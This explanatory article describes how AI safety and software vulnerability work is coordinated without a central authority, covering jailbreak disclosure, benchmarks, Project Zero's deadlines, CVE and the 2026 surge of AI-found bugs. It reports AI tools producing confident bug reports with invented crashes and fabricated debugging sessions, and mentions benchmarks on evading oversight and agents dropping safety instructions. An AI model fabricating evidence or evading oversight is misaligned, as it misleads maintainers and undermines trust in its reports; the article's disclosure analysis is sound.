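# How AI safety work is coordinated without a central authority

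## What it means to coordinate safety work with nobody in charge

In informal coordination, people or organisations fit their work together through norms, shared tools or incentives, and none of them can order the others to comply. Much AI safety work is coordinated this way. Companies, academics, volunteers and a few government bodies look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tell one another about some of it, and fix what they can. Aviation relies on orders instead, so a recent software fault in an airliner makes a useful comparison.

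On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue pitched nose-down without any command and briefly lost altitude. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) attributes the event to a weakness that a software update had introduced in one of the onboard computers. On 28 November EASA issued an emergency order, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a matching one the same day. Operators had to replace or modify the affected computer before the aircraft flew again, except for a few short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that the order covered 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work. Such orders are legally binding. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European order in July, states that "no person may operate an aircraft to which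 an AD applies" except as the directive (the "AD") requires.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets several companies' chatbots to explain how to build a weapon. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies do not by default pass on the reports they receive about such problems, so the researcher has to notify every affected company and hope that each one acts.

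### Some terms

Longpre and colleagues use *flaw* as the broadest term, for any condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets a safety, security or similar policy be violated. Something can be a flaw even if nobody intended harm and none has happened yet. For example, a chatbot that gives bad mental-health advice has a flaw. *Vulnerability* is a narrower term for a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies that pay outsiders for reports about their AI systems often pay only for security problems. Someone who documents the chatbot's bad advice may therefore find that no programme covers it.

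A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. In AI, this often means searching for inputs that produce bad behaviour, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Much red-teaming is therefore in effect a search for jailbreaks.

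A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. An *evaluation harness* is the software that gives a model the tasks and scores its answers. Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and get different scores because their harnesses or settings differ. Teams also need to be careful about what a benchmark measures. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that maintains shared tests, separates safety evaluation, which tests whether a system produces harmful output, from jailbreak evaluation, which tests whether its safeguards hold under attack. An earlier version of that benchmark ran both with the same hazards, evaluators and grading criteria, so that the difference between the two results would show how much the attacks reduced safety.

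### Why the work needs coordinating

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has a private mailing list for security bugs. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that a flood of AI-generated reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", with "different people finding the same things with the same tools". His message, reproduced by GamingOnLinux (2026), said people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month before. The extra work fell on the kernel's *maintainers*, the people, often volunteers, who decide what goes into an open-source project and fix its bugs. Each reporter may have acted sensibly, because outsiders cannot see on a private list that somebody else has already reported the same bug.

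Many researchers study the same problems and leave others unexamined. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they test for. They found that 170 covered known risks defined in advance, 33 looked for new forms of risks that researchers expected but did not yet fully understand, and only two could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI research. This is less surprising than it sounds, because most of the six were general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the analysis does not cover what labs test in private.

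That gap has since narrowed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covers 40 core benchmarks, lists six that deal mainly with autonomy and control, all from 2025 or 2026. It also names a more mundane danger that no benchmark tests, which is that an agent may drop its safety instructions when it condenses its own long history to save space. So gaps do close without anyone assigning the work, but the order depends on what interests the people doing it.

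Many published evaluation results can't be compared. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Several organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of these differences will be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. Readers usually can't tell, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Reuel and colleagues call this "a coordination problem", and add that the burden falls on the people who rely on the scores, not on those who build the tests.

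The last failure is that people publish flaws before anyone has fixed them. Many jailbreaks end up on social media, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of finding out where to report them. Longpre and Appel explain that similar systems often share the same weaknesses. A post about one firm's chatbot may therefore give attackers a working method against another firm that has had no warning.

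Economists have a standard explanation for why useful shared work goes undone. A *public good* is something people can benefit from whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Examples include street lighting, a bug fix in shared software and a well-maintained benchmark. *Free riding* means taking the benefit and leaving the work to others. If enough people do it, too little of the good is produced, even though everyone would gain from having more. For example, if a lab spends a month developing a defence against a jailbreak and then publishes it, its competitors get the defence without doing any of the work.

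But free riding does not explain everything above. The people who swamped the Linux list were, if anything, too eager to contribute. They lacked information about one another. Some of the methods below give people a reason to contribute, and others mainly help them see what everyone else is doing.

### What stands in for orders

The best-known method is a shared deadline. In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder reports a vulnerability privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The agreed period of secrecy is called an *embargo*. Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters, has long given software makers 90 days. The finder cannot force a fix, but a set publication date gives the software maker a reason to finish one before then.

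Using a common format or tool requires less of people. Every Eval Ever, a shared format for recording test results, has converters for the output of three widely used harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI), so groups that never agreed on a harness can still pool their scores. The automatic conversion matters because, as Reuel and colleagues observe, evaluators have historically been slow to adopt forms and checklists that they must fill in by hand.

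Companies can all come to report the same test without any rule requiring it. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks in use. Only one, a broad exam across 57 subjects called MMLU, appeared for all five companies. Once rivals all publish a score, leaving it out invites questions. But reporting is selective. TruthfulQA, which tests for false answers, and BBQ, which tests for social bias, each appeared for just two of the five.

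Reputation motivates people through recognition and the risk of being ignored. Yu and colleagues note that public leaderboards, which rank models by score, reward achievement with recognition. A proposed addition to the Linux kernel's documentation, quoted by the maintainer Greg KH (2026) in a mailing-list reply, warned that AI-assisted reports sent without manual checking waste maintainers' time and "may be ignored". People who want maintainers to read their future reports therefore have a reason to check each one before sending it.

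A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so a project can get help from people who owe it nothing. It can also attract more reports than anyone can read. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, concerns like those on the Linux list had already led curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the Internet Bug Bounty to shut down or restrict their programmes.

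Finally, two parties that distrust each other may both trust an intermediary. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University is one such intermediary for software vulnerabilities that affect several companies. This kind of body is called a *clearinghouse*. It receives reports from many finders, removes duplicates and passes the rest to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel want one for AI that would also set how long sensitive flaws stay secret and handle requests for more time.

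Some of these coordination methods get stronger as more people take part, and others get weaker. A shared format becomes harder to abandon as more groups adopt it, because a group that leaves loses compatibility with the rest. Adding people to an embargo makes it more likely to fail, since any one of them can leak.

### Who does the work

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations to design their reporting system. The group gives a fair idea of the field: 14 academics, nine people from AI developers, six from databases of AI incidents and risks, five from AI safety organisations, four from coordination bodies such as CERT, three from bug bounty platforms, and eight others.

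The developers, or labs, matter most, because only the company can fix a flaw in a model that runs only on its own servers. Independent researchers work without a contract from the lab and at some legal risk, since terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can describe ordinary testing. This risk has led to calls for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. Non-profit groups maintain many of the shared tests and databases.

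That list has no separate categories for volunteer maintainers or funders. The maintainers do much of the *triage*, which means sorting incoming reports into real, false, duplicate, urgent and minor. The funders' influence is easy to overlook, and they can include the companies under study. *Evaluation Cards* criticises how developers report their results, and its acknowledgements list OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the supporters of one of its senior authors. This isn't evidence of bias, but it shows how few sources of money are wholly independent of the labs.

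Governments take part mostly as testers and advisers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models and publish guidance, but they have no power of their own to make a lab change a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary published in early 2026 by the think tank BISI, described existing frameworks as voluntary but said the European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act would start on 2 August 2026.

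### What to ask of any such arrangement

For the A320, the FAA assigned the cost of the work to the operators. It estimated labour at three hours, or $255, for each aircraft that needed the work, but the cost of parts was unknown. On the Linux list, an AI tool made reports easy to produce, but reading them took as long as ever, and the extra work fell to people who had never agreed to do it. An arrangement that relies on unpaid work can run for years and then fail quickly when the workload rises.

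Some breaches are easier to see than others. A leaked embargo is usually obvious, though who leaked it may not be. A missing test setting becomes visible once somebody builds a tool to look for it. Reuel and colleagues built one and examined 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported. The developers had filled in none of the basic settings, while the outsiders had filled in 16.6% on average. When a lab receives a warning relevant to its rivals and doesn't share it, there is no trace for others to find.

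The consequences of breaking a norm vary. An airline that flew an affected A320 with passengers would have broken the law. *Evaluation Cards* shows readers what a developer left out but deliberately gives no grades or pass marks. The kernel's maintainers can ignore a careless reporter, but this penalizes only reporters who want credit. Such penalties also come after the norm has been broken, which is tolerable for a sloppy bug report but much less so for *frontier risk*, the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control.

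Even when nobody is formally in charge, someone usually holds power in practice. Torvalds cannot tell a stranger with an AI tool to stop looking for bugs, but the kernel project changed the terms for every reporter at once when it declared that bugs found with AI are by their nature not secret and do not belong on a private list. Whoever maintains the list, writes the scoring rule, pays the prize or controls access to the model has similar leverage, without any formal authority over the people who depend on it.

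## Software vulnerability disclosure: how rivals settled on a deadline

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the early internet. It is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Administrators trying to stop it had no agreed way to find one another or share fixes. Within weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University, now known as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains that CERT/CC also brokers fixes among the affected *vendors* (the companies or projects that make the software) and publishes advisories once the fixes are out. CERT/CC has never had the power to make a vendor fix anything.

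### From silence to a deadline

In its early years CERT/CC generally waited for the vendor's fix before publishing a vulnerability, and it left out most of the technical detail. Vendors could therefore take as long as they liked, and some never replied to the people who reported vulnerabilities to them. In 1993 frustrated researchers and administrators got their own mailing list, Bugtraq, where members posted the full details of vulnerabilities, often with working attack code and sometimes without warning the vendor. This practice, called *full disclosure*, let users know what they were exposed to and embarrassed vendors into acting, but it also gave attackers the same information on the same day. Scott Culp of Microsoft criticized it in a 2001 essay as "information anarchy".

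By 2000 a compromise was emerging. That year a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report before the finder was free to publish. In October CERT/CC announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

Google's security researchers came to the same view more slowly. Google's Project Zero (2019) recounts that its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team replaced that practice with the 90-day deadline when it launched in 2014. Project Zero uses the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" only for the older practice.

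### Why vendors respect a date that nobody can enforce

The finder's threat to publish is credible because publishing has little downside for the finder and usually earns some credit. A team that reports hundreds of bugs also has a reputation to protect. If it let one large vendor miss a deadline, every other vendor would ask for the same treatment. Around the start of 2015, Google published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after both companies missed its 90-day deadline. Google then kept the deadline but softened it, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), by adding a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

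Project Zero also applies the rule to its employer, Google. *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public list of its reports, showed six overdue fixes on 3 November 2026, five of them for Google's Pixel and Android products.

A vendor that misses the deadline faces exposed customers, a rushed repair and a public record that it had three months' notice. It has reason to hurry whenever the extra cost of a quick fix is lower than the loss it expects if the flaw is published unfixed. Without a deadline, that expected loss can be close to zero, because only the vendor and the finder know about the flaw and any attacks mainly harm customers.

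One objection is that carrying out the threat also harms customers, who had no say in it. Project Zero answered that its reports usually describe only one of the flaws an attacker needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. This argument was reasonable when building an attack took weeks of expert work, but it is weaker now that AI does much of that work.

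A deadline can also shift effort from one bug to another without adding any. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix the bugs it reports before those reported without a deadline. It hopes that more researchers will set deadlines, so that vendors have to invest in fixing everything important on time. That may work for a company with money to spend, but a deadline has much less effect on a vendor that has gone out of business or sells devices it cannot update.

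### One report, from filing to publication

On 3 July 2026 Project Zero reported a flaw in Xclipse, a Samsung graphics processor. Until then, what happened to the flaw depended on the finder. Someone else who found it could have sold it to a broker or a spy agency, or posted it online.

A vendor that receives a report can ignore it, deny that the bug matters or threaten to sue. If the vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero immediately publishes the details, along with an assessment of the vendor's response. The team says this has noticeably improved vendors' triage.

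The embargo on the Xclipse flaw was due to end on 1 October, day 90. Anyone who knows about a flaw can leak it during the embargo, so Project Zero by default declines to share reports with other affected organisations. It says wider sharing has led to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. An attacker may also find the same flaw independently, which no agreement between finder and vendor can prevent. If Project Zero learns that attackers are already using a flaw, it shortens the deadline from 90 days to seven.

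Samsung's chip division fixed the flaw on 5 October, day 94. Under the rule at the time, a vendor that had promised a patch by day 104 could ask for the grace period, and the details would stay private until day 120, 31 October. A patch can reveal the flaw sooner, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In open-source software, the fix is visible as soon as a developer posts it.

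A component maker's fix also doesn't protect a phone until the phone's manufacturer builds it into an update and the owner installs it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, named the manufacturer's delay the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, the team began announcing each report within a week of filing it, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details, so that manufacturers further down the chain could prepare. Its public list has a column for the first date on which a user's device is known to have received each fix. The entry for Xclipse is "Unknown", as it is for 46 of the 57 reports filed and closed in 2026 up to early November.

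In the last step, the finder publishes the report and the vendor issues an advisory, normally with an identifying number from the CVE programme. This step can also fail, for instance if the finder has signed a nondisclosure agreement to take part in a bug bounty.

### Google's rule before and after November 2026

From 2021 Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. Vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and if they met the deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a bug patched on day 47, with the details published on day 77.

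On 13 November 2026, the team replaced this rule with a simpler one, which Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, with no installation or grace period. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. A separate Google policy still covers flaws that attackers are already using. The team may publish early if others have made the details public or the vendor asks it to.

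Silvanovich gives two reasons for dropping the installation period. The first is that attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details for another month hides little from them and may give users a false sense of safety. The second is that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each bug counts as fixed.

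The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that bugs with a short deadline would take priority over more severe ones, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The gradual schedule is a response to these concerns, and recent fix times suggest they were well founded. Of the 57 closed reports on the 2026 list, vendors dealt with 36 within 60 days but only 19 within 30. These figures make vendors look faster than they are, because they leave out reports that are still open. Fix times also varied widely between vendors. The FreeType project, which maintains software for displaying fonts, took between zero and four days to deal with each of its four bugs. Samsung's mobile division took between 36 and 77 days for each of its eight, so it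 would have missed a 30-day deadline every time.

Ending the grace period matters too. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 238 of 1,927 bugs in the two weeks after day 90. If there had been no grace period and vendors had worked no faster, Project Zero would have published all 238 before a fix existed. The Xclipse flaw would have become public four days before Samsung fixed it.

### Evidence that publication speeds up patches

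Of those 1,927 bugs, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, and only 60 became public without a patch. Project Zero also says that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its updates. But these numbers lack a comparison group. Vendors were investing more in security over the same period for other reasons, and they may treat a report from Google differently from a stranger's.

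*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) had a better basis for comparison. It combined records from CERT/CC with records from SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, so its data included both public flaws and flaws that only the vendor knew about. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch an unpatched flaw on any given day, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

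The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long public and private flaws went unpatched, using data from 2001 to 2003 that the same researchers had made available. The curves went against the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. But the plot doesn't adjust for differences between the two groups, and vendors patch severe flaws faster. If finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, private flaws will get quicker patches even if publicity does help. The 137% estimate therefore depends on how well the statistical model separates the effect of severity from that of publicity, which is a reason to treat it as a rough figure.

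Arora and colleagues also measured the effect of publication, which differs somewhat from the effect of a threat to publish in 90 days. A patch that arrives 29 days sooner may still leave users worse off if attackers have the details in the meantime. The argument for a deadline is that vendors hurry to avoid publication, so users get most of the extra speed with less exposure. The study supports the claim that vendors respond to publicity. How much they respond in advance is harder to measure, although the large number of fixes in the two weeks after day 90 suggests that many vendors plan around the date.

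The study found that open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed software, as FreeType still does. It also found that vendors were slower to patch vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and that its analysis was useful to them. If they are right, a trusted intermediary can speed up repairs without the power to give vendors orders.

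### When one flaw affects many vendors

A vendor can choose when to release a patch if the flaw affects only its own products. When other vendors' products share the flaw, the first patch can reveal it to attackers before those vendors are ready.

In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw of this kind in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use to reach one another. A computer that looks up a name for its users attaches a random number to each query and accepts the first answer with the same number. There were only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker could send a burst of forged answers and hope that one matched. If none did, the computer would usually store the genuine answer and not ask again for hours. Kaminsky realized that an attacker could avoid this wait by requesting a series of made-up names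 in the same domain. Each name gave the attacker another chance, and one correct guess could redirect a bank's whole domain, including its real address.

Kaminsky told a few DNS experts, and 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March. They chose a fix that also made the computer send each query from a random port, one of tens of thousands of numbered channels. A forger then had to guess both numbers, out of billions of combinations. The fix didn't point directly to Kaminsky's trick, because it made every kind of forged answer harder. On 8 July Microsoft, Cisco, the maintainers of the most widely used DNS software and many others released their patches together.

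Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk in August. Thirteen days later, on 21 July, one researcher published a guess that came close, and a security firm that knew the details then posted them by mistake. Attack code followed within days. By then administrators had had almost two weeks to install the patches, but many had not.

The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown were much harder to keep secret. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a hostile program can use them to work out passwords and other secrets. Project Zero reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Repairs required changes to operating systems, web browsers and cloud services, so the companies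 agreed to wait until 9 January 2018 to disclose the flaws. By July 2025, Project Zero had made ten exceptions to its deadline in 2,103 cases, and this one was the longest, at 216 days.

The embargo broke six days early. Linux developers work in public, and in late 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing through a major change to how the kernel separates its memory from that of other programs. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked the developers to exempt AMD's chips and explained which kind of early execution those chips did not allow. The explanation strongly hinted at the flaw. The news site The Register reported the outline of the flaw on 2 January, and Google and the other researchers published the next day.

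Some people who needed the information never received it. Intel had told selected customers but not the US government's computer emergency team. CERT/CC found out along with the public, and in its first advisory it recommended replacing affected processors, but it soon withdrew that advice. The developers of the FreeBSD operating system were told in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a similar system, were not told at all. There was no rule for whom to include, so the chip makers had mostly decided for themselves.

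In both episodes outsiders worked out the flaw from clues, but in the 2008 DNS case patches were already available. The DNS group was small and needed about three months, and its fix revealed little about the flaw. For Spectre and Meltdown, companies had to keep the secret for seven months while some of the repair work was done in public. Longer embargoes usually involve more people, since a harder repair needs both more time and more workers.

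### Vultron: writing the unwritten rules down

CERT/CC has tried to turn this kind of multi-vendor disclosure into an explicit set of rules. Allen Householder, one of its researchers, published the design in 2022 as Vultron, a protocol that specifies what messages participants can send one another and what each should do on receiving them. It does not need a central server or a body in charge of the case.

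Vultron tracks what each participant has done with the report: received it, judged it valid or invalid, accepted the work, put the work off, or closed the report. It also tracks the embargo, which someone proposes and others accept, and which they can later revise or end. If people propose different lengths, Vultron recommends accepting the shortest at once and negotiating an extension afterwards, so that an argument over dates does not leave the flaw without an embargo.

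Whether an embargo makes sense depends partly on the state of the flaw. Repair has four possible stages: the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, the vendor knows but has no fix, a fix is ready, or users have installed it. At each stage, the public may or may not know about the flaw, attack code may or may not be public, and attacks may or may not have begun. These eight combinations across four stages give 32 possible states. An embargo makes sense only in the four states where the public doesn't know about the flaw, no attack code is public, and no attacks have begun. Once any of these conditions changes, participants should end the embargo.

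Under these rules, each participant in the Spectre and Meltdown disclosures would have had a recorded status and a clear trigger for ending the embargo, though Intel would still not have had to invite OpenBSD. Vultron can reveal disagreements sooner, but participants still have to settle them by persuasion or by publishing.

### The numbering system underneath

All this depends on people knowing they are talking about the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, begun in 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. For instance, CVE-2023-24033 is a flaw in Samsung's Exynos modems that Project Zero kept private for 174 days. Vendors, security tools and government warnings use these numbers. Several hundred organisations, many of them vendors, can assign them.

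Tod Beardsley, who sits on the CVE programme's board, described its structure in July 2026 for the security company runZero. CVE is an international volunteer effort with a self-governing board. The non-profit MITRE Corporation runs the technical side, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the programme. CISA holds only three of the board's 24 seats, but Beardsley thinks its funding gives it outsized influence.

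On 15 April 2025 MITRE confirmed that its federal funding for the CVE program would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension lasted 11 months, and CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* put the contract at $57.8 million. The Record reported that the contract paid for, among other things, the CVE website and about a dozen analysts. Organisations around the world relied on this service but had not secured another source of funding for it.

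Alternatives appeared almost at once. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that one board member had announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to carry on MITRE's work, while Luxembourg's computer emergency centre had launched a decentralised numbering scheme. The foundation wanted CISA to be one contributor among several, but CISA later published plans in which it appeared to assert its own control. The European Union also launched a vulnerability database. These projects provide some backup, but if several schemes number the same flaws separately, defenders lose much of the benefit of a common name.

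The CVE program no longer faces an immediate loss of funding. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and removed the approaching expiry date. Sources told the magazine that CVE appeared to have become a protected line in CISA's budget. But even board members could not see the terms, according to a daily.dev summary of the article.

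A proposed amendment to the US defence bill for 2027 would go further and place the programme under CISA by law. It would cut the board to 15 members and let CISA's director fill the rotating seats, but the director could remove members only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. The programme's funding would no longer expire at the end of a fiscal year. Beardsley likes the idea of a board with real authority over the programme's operator, but he worries that overt US control could lead other countries to build their own systems. The House of Representatives did not vote on the amendment that summer, because on 30 June it rejected the rule for debating the whole bill. In August officials warned against rules that could make the programme less adaptable, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

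The CVE programme had published more than 67,000 new vulnerability records in 2026 by mid-September. CISA then released a plan to improve the quality of the records, but some of the specialists interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) were sceptical. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said the plan would do nothing about the most important problem. A large and growing share of new records does not identify the affected software in machine-readable form, so a company's security tools may have no automatic way to tell whether the company uses it.

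## The flood of AI-found bugs in 2026: when finding outran fixing

Through 2025, curl's maintainers received a growing number of reports about vulnerabilities that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and leader, examined one such report. It cited a faulty function that was not in curl, described a crash that had never happened, and included an invented debugging session as proof. AI models write these reports in the polite, confident style of an expert, so a maintainer has to investigate before rejecting them. curl had paid for reports since April 2019, which gave people a reason to send in whatever their AI tool produced. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

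### False reports, then accurate ones

The junk stopped, but the number of reports went up. In March curl reopened its form on HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports. A month later, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and that 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *curl up 2026 summary*, 2026).

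Improved AI tools are a likelier main reason for the better quality than the end of the bounty. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Git, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. On 27 January 2026 the project announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system built by the security company AISLE (Schneier 2026, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*).

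Willy Tarreau, who helps run the Linux kernel's private security list, described a similar change in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to perhaps ten a week, but the increase was all junk. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, roughly twenty times the original rate. Most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The list had also begun to receive daily cases of two people reporting the same bug.

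### What an accurate report costs

Accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days, nearly all of it spent deciding whether the bug is a vulnerability. Once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, fixing it is usually quick. A maintainer also has to find out when the bug entered the code, write an advisory and correspond with the finder.

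Most of this effort goes into reports that turn out not to describe a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, went through 45 findings from a single AI scan. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The last was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Ordinary bugs are worth fixing, but they don't need a private channel, an advisory or an urgent reply.

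In his talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, before anyone fixed anything. The half hour is an assumption, and curl's experience suggests it is too low for findings that look real.

Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week on curl, plus late nights, and in May he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. By 12 June the project had eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, up from thirteen a week earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Three days later Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, announced a holiday from 1 July until 3 August, during which curl would accept no vulnerability reports by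 form or by email. Afterwards Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, summed up the month as "fine" and called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

The risk of such a pause is that an attacker may find a bug while the form is closed to people who would have reported it. Stenberg judged the pause by its effect on the maintainers, but attacks on curl's users during July could take much longer to come to light.

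### Why the kernel handles AI-found bugs in public

The kernel project changed its rules instead of closing its list. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that new documentation arrived with Linux 7.1 in May. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". The security team says this is because several researchers keep finding such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. An embargo does little good when that happens.

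An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* already let finders report a bug straight to a public list if anyone could find it again with a widely available automated scanner. The new rule treats AI tools the same way as these scanners.

One developer wanted the documentation to say that anything found by regular AI tools should always go to public lists. Tarreau, in *Documentation*, replied that he was fine with that but wanted to add an "except..." and did not know how to phrase it. The published text has two qualifications. Finders must not post a *reproducer*, the code or steps that trigger the bug, and anyone unsure whether a bug is serious enough for the security list should report it privately.

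Around the start of December, Torvalds merged a rewrite that sets out the procedure in more detail, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). The finder posts the fix and a description of it on the public lists, without explaining how to exploit the bug, and sends the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers. A private fix misses the automated tests and outside review that a public fix gets before anyone merges it, and it ends up on the public lists anyway.

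Under the rewrite, finders must also do more of the work. New reporters must send one report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more. If they don't answer questions within seven days, the team will probably drop the report.

The procedure gives less protection to people who get Linux from a *distribution*, such as Red Hat or Ubuntu, which packages the kernel with other software. A public fix does not protect them until the distribution ships it. In spring 2026, attack code for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail became public before the distributions had patches ready. The flaw's finders discussed this failure with Wilson (2026) in *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*.

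Distributions have their own private list, where embargoes run from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel team instead counts from the day a fix is available and normally allows seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. It therefore asks finders not to contact the distributions until its maintainers have accepted a fix.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The fullest public record of AI bug-finding comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for general release. About 50 partners used it on their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. These counts from Anthropic (2026) show what had happened to the open-source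 findings by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |
| Reported to maintainers in total | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
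| Patched | 629 |

The six firms that check findings for Anthropic had reviewed about 17% of the candidates. They judged 94.2% of those valid, a category that includes bugs somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. This explains part of the gap between 6,009 confirmed findings and 1,862 reported ones. Anthropic also says it has many confirmed bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

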